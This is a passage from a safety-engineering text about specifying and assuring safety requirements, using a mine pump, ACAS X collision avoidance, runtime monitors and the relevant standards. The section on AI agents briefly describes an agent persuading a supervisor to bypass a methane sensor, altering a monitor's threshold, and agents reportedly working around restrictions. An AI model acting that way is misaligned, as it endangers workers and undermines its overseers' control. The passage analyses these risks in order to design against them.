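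- **Actions.** These are the possible instructions, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and giving no instruction.
- **Transitions.** These are the probabilities of each next state. The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- **Costs.** A collision costs a great deal. Giving an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it costs less.

The expected total cost of action *a* in state *s* is

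*C*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *C*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′. The sum covers every possible next state, and "min" selects the action *a*′ with the lowest cost in that state. A computer starts at the end of the encounter, where the costs are known, and works backwards until the table is full.

In flight, the software looks up the costs and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's cost over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if climbing has a 60% chance of a cost of 10 and a 40% chance of a cost of 50, its expected cost is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26.

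The optimised table contains behaviour that few people would have written as a rule. In a simplified version with only three actions, the table gives no instruction in some states where a collision is imminent. In the model, neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision, so an instruction would only add a penalty. A hazard analysis would probably list "no instruction when a collision is imminent" as an unsafe control action. Giving no instruction is defensible only if the model correctly represents how fast the pilot and the aircraft can respond.

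The designers still wrote some requirements by hand, as costs added during the lookup. These cover things that were hard to include in the model, such as a rule against telling a pilot to descend when the aircraft is already close to the ground. The designers also had to choose the original costs. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which the team repeatedly measured safety and alert rates and adjusted the logic. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all cared about the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts, so the costs were partly a negotiated requirement.

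The flight software became simpler because manufacturers now program a lookup instead of a large set of rules. According to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), the FAA classes a missing or incorrect instruction as hazardous and requires Level B of the airborne software standard DO-178C, the second strictest of its five levels. This protects well against a faulty lookup, but even a perfect lookup would reproduce a badly chosen cost.

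### Testing and proving the table

To test ACAS X, engineers simulate encounters drawn from a statistical model based on nine months of radar tracks from across the United States. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If these happen once in a billion encounters, ordinary simulation needs billions of runs. The engineers can instead generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic and weight the results to correct for the difference.

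*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning in a second program that searches for the most likely sequences of events in which the system ends up in a near collision. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system has none.

Real flights revealed problems that the simulations had not settled. The team flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance issues. Nine months of use on ordinary flights then led to changes in the system's traffic alerts and its tracking of other aircraft.

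A proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved which positions and speeds make each instruction safe. They compared these safe regions with the table in a development version of ACAS X and found cases, not removed by simulation and optimisation, where the table's advice conflicted with the theorem.

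Their proof assumed that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity, a serious limitation because real pilots turn and level off. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can choose its own manoeuvres. The paper proves conditions under which a safe response always exists, but someone still has to check that the table gives that response.

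### Neural-network versions

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, also gives horizontal instructions, so it needs more variables and a much larger table. Researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table, which reduced storage by a factor of about 1,000. But a network that is accurate on average can still choose an action that differs from the table's in a few states, and those states may be dangerous.

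*Reluplex* (2017) tested 45 such networks against ten properties. Some were common sense, for example that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. Each network had 300 units that either pass on their input or output zero, so checking every combination could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Its tool postponed most of the splitting into cases and had to check only a small fraction of them. It proved several of the properties and found counterexamples to others.

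These networks became a standard benchmark for neural-network verification. In the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, each tool receives networks, properties to check and a time limit. The tool α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs, and divides the problem into smaller parts when those bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds. It solved more of the benchmarks than its rivals, but it may still be unable to verify a given controller.

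Most of these benchmarks also concern a single decision. A pump network might satisfy "if methane is at 1.1% or more, choose off" and still let the mine flood by repeatedly stopping the pump too early. Finding this fault requires checking the network together with a model of the mine over many steps. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such closed loops, including pendulums, cars and docking spacecraft. These checks are harder than checking a single decision because small errors in the calculated limits grow from step to step.

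### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

The approved standard for airliners, ACAS Xa, uses the table, not a neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing* expected wide deployment "in the near future" after the standards body accepted the system in 2018. The FAA approved the equipment standard in 2020, but by spring 2026 it had certified no commercial unit, according to The Air Current. In March 2026 the FAA issued the standard that lets manufacturers certify ACAS Xu. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that Europe already permits ACAS Xa but nobody has deployed it. A manufacturer told AIN that ACAS Xa would enter service in the 2030s at the earliest.

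A collision near Washington in January 2025 renewed interest in the system. An airliner with TCAS II and an Army helicopter collided about 300 feet above the ground, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. TCAS worked as specified. It warned the airliner's crew of traffic about 20 seconds before impact but gave no instruction, because it is designed to give none below 900 feet during a descent.

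In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic warning 8 seconds earlier. But its designers had kept the old altitude limits, so it would not have told the pilots what to do either. The Air Current traces the limits to the 1970s and 1980s, when transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one waiting on the runway. The designers kept them so that the new system would be familiar to crews trained on TCAS. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The optimiser could not have found this improvement because the designers had fixed the limits by hand.

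The Board wants the FAA to require ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would start the process. A final rule could come four years after an expert committee begins work, according to the timetable in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). On 17 November, House and Senate negotiators agreed in principle on a different requirement, for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reports that the rules for military aircraft are still under negotiation.

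### Why a penalty is not a constraint

ACAS X accepts some collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts, and its designers intended this. The mine's engineers do not want to trade methane against water in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that they charge the scheduler 100 for running in methane and 150 for a flood. When the water is high and methane is at the limit, the scheduler compares two totals:

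| Action | Methane charge | Flood charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The scheduler runs the pump in methane whenever that avoids the flood. If the probability of a flood is *q*, leaving the pump off has an expected penalty of 150*q*, so the scheduler runs it when *q* is above two thirds. This optimises exactly the objective the engineers gave it, but breaks constraint C-2, which forbids starting the pump at 1.5% methane at any water level.

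The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for running the pump in methane. At 1,000, the scheduler would let the mine flood rather than run the pump when methane was certain to be over the limit. But the concentration is rarely certain. If the scheduler estimates a probability *p* that methane is over the limit, the expected penalty for running is 1,000*p*, and it will run the pump to avoid a certain flood whenever *p* is below 0.15. Raising the penalty to a million lowers this threshold to 0.00015. The penalty therefore sets how much risk of running in methane the scheduler accepts, and the engineers should choose it on that basis.

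The unit of the penalty also matters. If the 100 applies once per leak, the penalty is the same for one second in methane as for the full hour, so the scheduler gains nothing by stopping early. If it applies to every minute, two minutes in methane carry a larger penalty than the flood.

A large enough penalty can work as a constraint in some conditions. When two aircraft both have ACAS X, one sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the second aircraft's software adds a large penalty to every climb. If the penalty exceeds any possible benefit of climbing, the software will never choose to climb. This works because the software has the message as an input and applies the penalty directly when it chooses an action. A penalty in a training simulator is weaker because the scheduler only learns an estimate of it, and that estimate may be poor in situations that were rare in training.

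In constrained reinforcement learning, the program minimises one quantity while keeping the expected total of another below a limit. This is closer to a requirement because nobody has to choose a weight for methane relative to water. But the limit normally applies to an average. "At most one minute in methane per leak on average" permits an hour in one leak out of 60. The mine's requirement applies to every moment of every leak, so it must be enforced at every moment.

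### The same limit as a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately specified part that watches operation and forces a safe action when a limit or an assumption is broken. For the scheduler, the requirement could be:

"If the methane reading reaches 1.1%, then the monitor shall command the contactor to open within 2 seconds and keep it open until the restart conditions hold, whatever the scheduler requests."

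The monitor would also take over the earlier responses to silent, stuck and flooded sensors. It has no objective, so no amount of water can cause it to allow the pump to run. The engineers can write it as a table, check it with the tools already described and test it to a failure probability of 0.002 without having to understand the scheduler.

The monitor enforces the 1.5% requirement only if several assumptions hold. The figures are the same illustrative ones as before:

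| Subject | What the monitor assumes |
|---|---|
| Sensor | It reads at most 0.1 points low and lags by at most 10 seconds |
| Gas | Methane rises by at most 0.02 percentage points per second |
| Monitor's own timing | It gets a reading every second and needs at most one more second to act |
| Stopping | The contactor opens within 1 second, and a motor without power cannot ignite gas, even while it is hot or still turning |
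| Separation | The scheduler cannot change the sensor's readings, the threshold or the contactor's wiring, or slow the monitor down |

The timing margin is small. If the installer adds a changeover switch between the scheduler and the motor, and the switch takes 3 seconds to operate, the total delay rises from 13 to 16 seconds. The motor could then run until methane reached 1.1 + 0.1 + 16 × 0.02 = 1.52%. The threshold would have to fall to 1.08% to keep that figure at 1.5%.

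This monitor does not protect against flooding, which could occur if a scheduler leaves the pump off too long to save electricity. Turning the pump off is not a safe response to flooding, so the second monitor needs a controller to hand over to. Zheng and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which engineers call a Simplex architecture. A learned controller runs the process, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. The pump's original tables could be that controller. The monitor must switch while the simpler controller can still succeed. If it switches at the high mark, the whole reserve is still available if methane then stops the pump. If it waits until most of the reserve is full, people may have too little time to leave.

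Zheng and colleagues also want each learned component to have a contract that states its assumptions about sensor quality, delays and operating conditions, and the requirements its outputs should satisfy. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a doubtful value. These reports are useful, but a component may fail to detect that it is outside its domain, so the monitor should not depend on them.

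Learning can also undermine the monitor's reliability target. That target, 0.002, was based on one demand every two years. A scheduler that restarts the pump as soon as the monitor allows could turn one long leak into many stops. If the monitor meets its target with yearly tests, it develops about 0.004 dangerous faults a year. With frequent demands, almost every fault would cause a missed stop before the next test. Using the earlier figures for the other protection and for ignition, the mine would have up to 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00004 explosions a year, four times the tolerable rate. The specification should therefore limit how often the scheduler may trigger the monitor, and the engineers should count the interventions.

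### An assurance process for reinforcement learning

AMLAS, the York safety assurance process for learned components, relies on labelled data sets, which a controller trained by trial and error does not have. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process for these controllers as AMLAS-RL, which keeps the six stages but changes what some of them produce.

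Imrie and colleagues find that the second stage, which turns system requirements into measures of a model's output, makes less sense for a controller, because one action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. Engineers have to judge a sequence of actions, so the component's requirements overlap with the system's. The engineers also mark which requirements conflict with the main goal, since an optimiser is most likely to sacrifice those.

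The third stage produces three plans instead of data sets. A training plan covers the simulator, the practice runs and how the developers will track progress. An internal test plan sets out the developers' own checks, and an independent team writes the verification plan. The four headings for data now apply to the simulator. It must behave like the real process (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and produce inputs like those the controller will receive (relevance), and training must revisit the situations that matter (balance). Imrie and colleagues warn that the reward gives little information about overall behaviour. A rising score shows that the program is learning something, but the behaviour it learns can be unsafe, as the pump's charges of 100 and 150 show.

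Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out. It must avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that could damage its cargo. There are three requirements:

- It shall arrive with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It shall not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

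Imrie and colleagues judge these requirements clear enough to pass to the developers without translation, but the last two need more work. Their hazard study found a substantial risk after about 20 steps in unsafe zones in total. The requirement omits "in total", so a vehicle that made five visits of 20 steps each could count as compliant. The collision requirement presumably allows a collision in at most one mission in ten, but it could also mean that the vehicle needs to avoid the obstacle only one time in ten. An optimiser will not flag either ambiguity, so whoever writes the reward function will have to choose a meaning for each requirement.

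### Trials in chemical plants

Reinforcement learning already controls some process equipment. In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller run part of a distillation plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves to keep the liquid level and product quality right while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not been able to do this, so operators had been setting the valves by hand. The plant later passed to ENEOS Materials, which adopted the controller for regular use in 2023 after about a year of trials. The companies reported that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by about 40%.

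That saving is relative to manual control, so it does not show how the controller would compare with a better conventional controller. The safety evidence is also limited, because 35 days without an accident is only 840 hours, while even SIL 1 in continuous operation allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

The controller did not have to meet such a target because it replaced only the operators' valve adjustments. Conventional alarms, interlocks (fixed rules that block or stop equipment) and emergency shutdown still protected the plant. The mine could divide its system in the same way, with the scheduler choosing when to pump and the methane stop running on a separate controller. A bad schedule would then waste electricity or place more demands on the methane stop, but could not disable it.

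### Agents with an open-ended list of actions

The scheduler has only two commands, so an analyst can consider every way each could be unsafe. A general-purpose AI agent, by contrast, is a language model connected to tools, and it may write programs, search files, send messages and change settings. If the mine gave an agent 20 tools, it could make ten tool calls in 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Each call can also contain any text, so the agent could use the same messaging tool to report a leak or to persuade the supervisor to bypass the methane sensor.

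STPA's third step examines each command in turn, so the analyst cannot finish it if the number of possible commands is unlimited. The analyst can instead list the channels through which the agent can affect other things, such as the motor, the maintenance records and the supervisor's screen, and ask what could go wrong through each. The designers can then restrict those channels. An agent that may only submit start and stop times in a fixed form is almost as easy to analyse as the scheduler. An agent with administrator access to the control computer could change the monitor's threshold, which would violate the separation assumption.

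*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* takes a similar approach to an agent that does research inside an AI company. According to the study, companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards. The study's control structure includes the agent, the software around it, automated monitors, human auditors and the developers. Most of the commands analysed pass between these parts. For example, the analysis covers what happens if the developers do not shut the agent down, shut it down without cause, shut it down too late or leave it off for too long.

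This shows that STPA can analyse the organisation around a model without explaining what happens inside it. It also draws attention to the people, since a late shutdown is as much a hazard here as a late pump stop. To support the method's value, the study cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found a set of defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, not an AI agent.

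The demonstration is weaker on completeness. Its 18 hazards came from an existing threat model, so the analysis did not test whether that model had missed any. The list is also longer and more detailed than Leveson and Thomas recommend. Several of the published entries describe a particular way the agent might leak data, and an agent may find a way not on the list.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had worked around restrictions to complete a task. Instructions to an agent are therefore a poor substitute for limits it cannot change.

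In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI at all, to keep people in charge of important decisions, and to build in ways to fail safely. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. Zheng and colleagues similarly want such models to help with perception, planning and specifications but not to control equipment directly.

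Human approval is useful but does not replace a monitor. A supervisor who approves dozens of sensible requests from an agent each day may fail to stop a dangerous one more often than 1 time in 10, HSE's typical failure figure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something more ambitious than a monitor for one limit. They want quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in general, built from three parts:

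- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Others can check the proof, so they do not have to trust the AI or whoever built it. The proof follows the same logic as the satisfaction argument. For the pump, the world model would contain the fastest rise in methane, the sensor's error and lag, and the contactor's delay. The specification would require the motor to be off before methane reaches 1.5%. The verifier could prove that the monitor ensures this whatever the scheduler does.

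The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for the tasks that matter most. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof covers only symbols, and that its value in the physical world depends on how accurately the model and the measured starting conditions match reality. Physics models a motor or a gas sensor well enough. But an agent that writes to the mine's staff acts through what they believe and do, so the world model would have to predict both. The specification is also a problem, because there is no agreed way to express "does not mislead the supervisor" as a formula.

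One reply from supporters of the proposal is that the model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of predicting everything. The pump's model, for example, assumes the fastest possible rise in gas without predicting any particular leak. This works if the pessimistic model still permits useful action. If the model assumed that the supervisor might do anything in response to a message, the agent would not be allowed to send one.

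They also propose representing uncertainty explicitly, with probabilities or a set of candidate models, and requiring safety across all of them. This protects against choosing the wrong candidate, but it doesn't help if none of the candidates is good. The radar-based model used to test ACAS X could represent many kinds of encounter, but real flights still showed that the system needed changes.

A third reply is that AI can help write and check the models, which would make much larger ones affordable. Automated proof could also make the verifier cheaper. Someone would still have to establish that the model describes the real world, and a larger model gives experts more to review.

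The most practical way to handle a false assumption in the model is to check the model against the world while the system runs, and to switch to a safe fallback when they disagree. For the mine, a second monitor could stop the pump if methane rises faster than 0.02 percentage points per second. This works only if a sensor can detect that the assumption is false and the fallback has time to act. If methane rises at 0.03 percentage points per second, the ordinary 1.1% rule acts too late, so the second monitor would have to respond before the reading reached 1.1%.

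ACAS X needed 15 months of tuning, even though its vertical logic covers only roughly the last minute before a possible collision and uses only a handful of variables, and its designers had a statistical model of real traffic to test it against. The proofs about it still hold only under stated assumptions about how aircraft move. A guarantee is realistic for a similarly narrow task, such as stopping a pump. If an agent can act through people and write its own programs, engineers can currently prove much more about the barriers between the agent and the equipment than about the agent itself.

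## Having the specification judged and keeping it valid in operation

Someone who did not write the pump's specification should judge it before the mine relies on it. Functional safety standards call this person an assessor. The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates anomalies on US national security space missions, reports that most satellite failures come from simple engineering mistakes, such as an overlooked requirement or mixed-up units. Routine reviews often miss these mistakes because reviewers can check equipment only against the requirements they know about. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the written requirements are right and how the engineers searched for missing ones.

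### The assessor's questions

| Question | Evidence | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which losses and hazards does the specification cover? | A control structure that includes the supervisor and maintenance staff | Every hazard is a broken component |
| 2. Does each hazard lead to a constraint, a requirement and a test? | Links from H-1 to C-6, to the 1.1% threshold and to its test | Requirements that nobody can connect to a hazard or a purpose |
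| 3. Does each number follow from a calculation? | The threshold calculation, with units | A round number copied from another mine |
| 4. Who owns each assumption? | A named person, a reason and the date of the last check | The owner has left or has never heard of it |
| 5. Where do the reliability estimates come from? | The mine's gas records and a sensitivity analysis | "SIL 2" with no failure probability |
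| 6. What happens when data or equipment fail? | A response to each missing, late or wrong input, and to a restart | The word "otherwise" |
| 7. Which checks did the engineers run, and on what model of the mine? | Tool reports, the environment model and a list of requirements reworded after a failed check | Nobody outside the project approved the rewording |
| 8. Who reviewed the specification, and were they independent? | Names, qualifications, findings and the resulting changes | A review that found nothing |
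| 9. If a component learns from data, how many independent events support its score? | The operating domain, hidden test data and a count of leaks | A score counted in readings |
| 10. What would show that an assumption has become false? | Monitored quantities, each with a limit and a response | Logs that nobody reads |

The order matters because an early gap can make later evidence worthless. If the engineers overlooked flooding, for example, even perfect model checks on the methane stop will not reveal the omission.

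The second question is about traceability, the ability to follow links between hazards, requirements, design and tests in both directions. An assessor cannot follow every link in a large specification but can sample some. Working down from a hazard such as H-1 may show that no test covers it. Working up from a detail, such as the one-minute delay before the pump restarts, may show that nobody remembers the reason for it. A link shows only that somebody connected two entries. If the test for the methane stop raises the simulated gas concentration by 0.01 percentage points per second, the links are complete, but the test does not cover the fastest rise expected in the mine.

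Independence usually means the reviewer does not answer to the project's manager. This makes it easier to report bad news, but an outsider may not know that methane gathers near the roof. The mine could ask its ventilation engineer to review the assumptions, then have the outsider check how the project team handled the engineer's comments.

### What the general standards require

IEC 61511, the process industries' version of IEC 61508, places its first assessment stage just after engineers finish the safety requirements specification, when a missing requirement is still easy to add.

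The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The final vote on the general part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts publication in early 2027. The new edition contains more detailed competence requirements and sets minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. According to IEC, its hardware part also clarifies the traceability rules. In February, IEC was still selling the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

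Engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures. The voting draft of the general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still lets them claim that a safety function achieves its target failure probability if they have met all the standard's requirements. The measures against systematic faults come from industrial experience and judgement. A SIL 2 certificate for the methane stop would therefore partly reflect that judgement, so the assessor should still ask for test results.

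DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, is especially strict about traceability. Engineers link each software requirement to a system requirement above it and to code and tests below it. If a requirement has nothing above it, they report it to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. At the stricter levels, they also measure which parts of the code their tests have run and investigate any part the tests missed. Both checks work badly for a neural network, in which a few lines of code multiply the inputs by a huge set of stored numbers. A single test may run every line, and nobody can trace any one number to a requirement.

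### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI, and the mine could have all of them. The methane estimator would be AI inside a safety function. The methane stop is a conventional safety function that protects equipment that a learned scheduler runs. A language model that drafts requirements is a tool for developing safety functions.

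A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. A follow-up series, TS 22440, will add them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of the series as a companion to the existing functional safety standards. The series was still unfinished in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples.

The drafts for the new IEC 61508 sort AI into three classes. Roughly, engineers can develop and review class I AI with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can still name the properties the component needs and find methods to achieve them, which they cannot do for class III. The 2025 draft of the general part applies to class I, and to class II if engineers also follow TS 22440. It mentions class III only to note that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs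 such software.

BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* lists all three classes in the matching clause for the software part, but the clause has no verb for classes II and III, so a reader can't tell whether it includes them. The mine's estimator would probably be class II, because its engineers can state a miss rate and an operating domain and know some ways to test them. Its supplier would have to argue for that classification and would need the finished TS 22440 to know what else to do.

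Other documents take different positions:

- **The 2010 edition of IEC 61508** mentions AI as a way to correct faults during operation and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. It has no method for a learned component like the estimator.
- **IEC 61511** has no specific rules for learned components.
- **Road vehicles.** ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, accepts AI in safety-related vehicle functions and describes the evidence needed to argue that the whole system is safe. In October 2026 ISO registered the vocabulary for a planned series of ISO 8800 standards.
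- **Aviation.** DO-178C does not forbid learned components, but they do not fit its chain from requirement to code. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for a joint standard on machine learning. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its own rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work alongside them.
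- **Railways.** iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes plans to amend the railway software standard so that it acknowledges AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

The main disagreement is over whether engineers have good enough evidence for learned components, but the available alternatives probably matter too. A car cannot recognise pedestrians by handwritten rules, so a standard that excluded learned components would rule out pedestrian recognition. Railway signalling already works without them. If an ordinary methane sensor can survive near the motor, the mine is more like the railway, and its assessor should ask why anyone wants the estimator in the safety function.

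### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on suppliers and users of AI. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product that certain EU laws regulate and an outside body must assess. These products include equipment for explosive atmospheres, including those in mines. An AI safety component is also high-risk if it helps run critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas or electricity.

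Suppliers of high-risk AI systems have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force by 29 July 2026, changed the timetable for these obligations (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One aim of the change was to let companies have the necessary standards before the obligations begin (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

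The later date would apply to the estimator if it were part of the pump's certified explosion protection. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case and describes a new mechanism for relief in particular sectors, so the supplier would have to check which product law applies. The Act lets a learned component perform a safety function but does not set a failure probability for it, so compliance would not show that the estimator misses at most 1 leak in 1,000.

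### Requirements discovered in flight

Even a specification that satisfies its assessor will have gaps. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied 189 reports of critical anomalies on seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Forty-four of the anomalies concerned the flight software. Engineers resolved 15 of these by changing only the code, 9 by changing the design and 11 by adding a new requirement. Faulty earlier patches caused two more.

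All 11 requirements were additions rather than corrections of wrong requirements. Seven dealt with rare events, such as debris that made it harder for a spacecraft to work out its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware. In one case, the software had switched off a failed component. Engineers then realised that its two backups might fail in a worse way, so they added a requirement that let the software switch the least damaged of the three back on.

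A second study, by Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, also counted misunderstandings, in which the software behaved correctly but surprised people. It compared the same 189 reports with 326 from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers:

| Discovery | Resolution | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement | Change the software | 35 | 11 |
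| New requirement | Change the operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | Improve the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding | No change | 22 | 4 |
| Total | | 65 of 326 | 25 of 189 |

The totals are not directly comparable, because the testing reports include minor anomalies and the operational ones do not. Teams put 3 of 38 new requirements into procedures rather than software during testing, but 7 of 18 during operation, probably because changing the software of a spacecraft in flight is risky. Procedures are also risky, because people forget them or leave. In their 2004 article, Lutz and Mikulski recommend changing the software when a mistake would have severe consequences.

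They also recommend learning from reports that turn out to be false alarms. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted, as its requirements specified. An operator could easily make the same mistake. At the mine, if a supervisor reports that the pump "started by itself" after a leak, the report reveals a similar gap in training, even though the controller followed its rules.

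Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better work before launch could have prevented the 11 additions. They still favour thorough hazard analysis, partly because a record of a contingency the team chose not to handle is useful if that contingency later occurs. The sample is small and comes from one laboratory. Spacecraft engineers also can't replace a broken part, so they compensate in software more often than engineers at a mine would need to.

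### Changes after start-up

Replacing a mine's equipment may invalidate an assumption in the specification. When a mine replaces a methane sensor, engineers can follow the links from the new sensor's lag and error to find which calculations to repeat. They should repeat those calculations before the sensor goes into service and rerun the tests that depend on them.

Reused software needs the same treatment even if nobody changes it, as the Ariane 5 accident showed. If a second mine buys the pump controller because it has worked for ten years, that history is evidence only about conditions that both mines share. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 revises its guidance on such "proven in use" arguments.

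A learned component can become less accurate without any change to its program. The contents list of TR 5469 published by Standards Australia lists data drift and concept drift separately. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as distant gas sensors that read higher in winter. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the value being estimated, such as when a new tunnel lets gas reach the motor without passing those sensors. Software can look for data drift in the readings it already receives. To detect concept drift, the mine has to compare the estimates with measurements taken at the motor, perhaps by sending someone with a portable detector after each change to the ventilation.

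Retraining may correct drift, but it produces a new component that needs its own validation. The mine could run the new estimator alongside the old one for a year without letting it control anything. This would provide plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about missed leaks, since the mine expects only one dangerous leak every two years. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment, but engineers still need to repeat the safety tests after those changes.

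### Monitoring the assumptions

Lutz and Mikulski point to work by Fickas and Feather (1995) on monitoring requirements while a system runs, so that engineers notice when the assumptions behind them change. To do this for the pump, the engineers take each assumption in the record, find something measurable that would show it to be false, and define a response. With the same illustrative figures as before:

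| Assumption | What to measure | Response if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Methane rises by at most 0.02 points per second | Rise between readings | Lower the threshold |
| The contactor opens within 1 second | Time until the motor current stops, at every stop | Repair it before restarting |
| The sensor lags by at most 10 seconds | Response to test gas | Replace the sensor or lower the threshold |
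| Water enters at 2 cubic metres a minute | Rise in water level while the pump is off | Order the evacuation earlier |
| Dangerous leaks occur 0.5 times a year | Number of methane stops | Recalculate the required reliability |
| The tunnels match the ventilation plan | Changes to the plan | Stop relying on the estimator |

Some assumptions take years to check. If dangerous leaks are independent and occur at the assumed rate of 0.5 a year, the probability of four or more in two years is only about 2%, so that many would be a strong reason to revise the rate. Two years without a leak would mean little, because the probability of that is 37% at the assumed rate.

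The rate at which methane rises can be checked during a single leak. Suppose the log shows it rising at 0.03 points per second. With the same sensor error and the same 13 seconds of delay, the threshold *T* must now satisfy

*T* + 0.1 + 13 × 0.03 ≤ 1.5, which gives *T* ≤ 1.01%

The 1.1% threshold is no longer justified, even if the motor stopped in time during that leak.

Changing 1.1% to 1.0% would not be enough, because the rate of rise also affects the responses to failures. A silent sensor adds a second of delay, since the controller waits 2 seconds for a reading instead of 1. A stuck contactor adds another second while the upstream switch opens:

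| Situation | Total delay | Highest threshold at 0.02 points per second | Highest threshold at 0.03 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methane stop | 13 seconds | 1.14% | 1.01% |
| Silent sensor or stuck contactor | 14 seconds | 1.12% | 0.98% |
| Silent sensor and stuck contactor | 15 seconds | 1.10% | 0.95% |

To keep all the original protection, the engineers have to lower the threshold to 0.95% or shorten a delay. They use traceability to find the other places where the old number appears, including the condition table, the restart rule, the model checker's formula and the tests. They also have to repeat the flooding calculation, because a lower threshold leaves less time for pumping.

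One leak at 0.03 points per second proves that the old limit was wrong, but it does not establish 0.03 as the new limit, because the next leak could be faster. The ventilation engineer, who is responsible for the assumption, has to find out why the gas rose so quickly and set a limit that allows for a faster rise.

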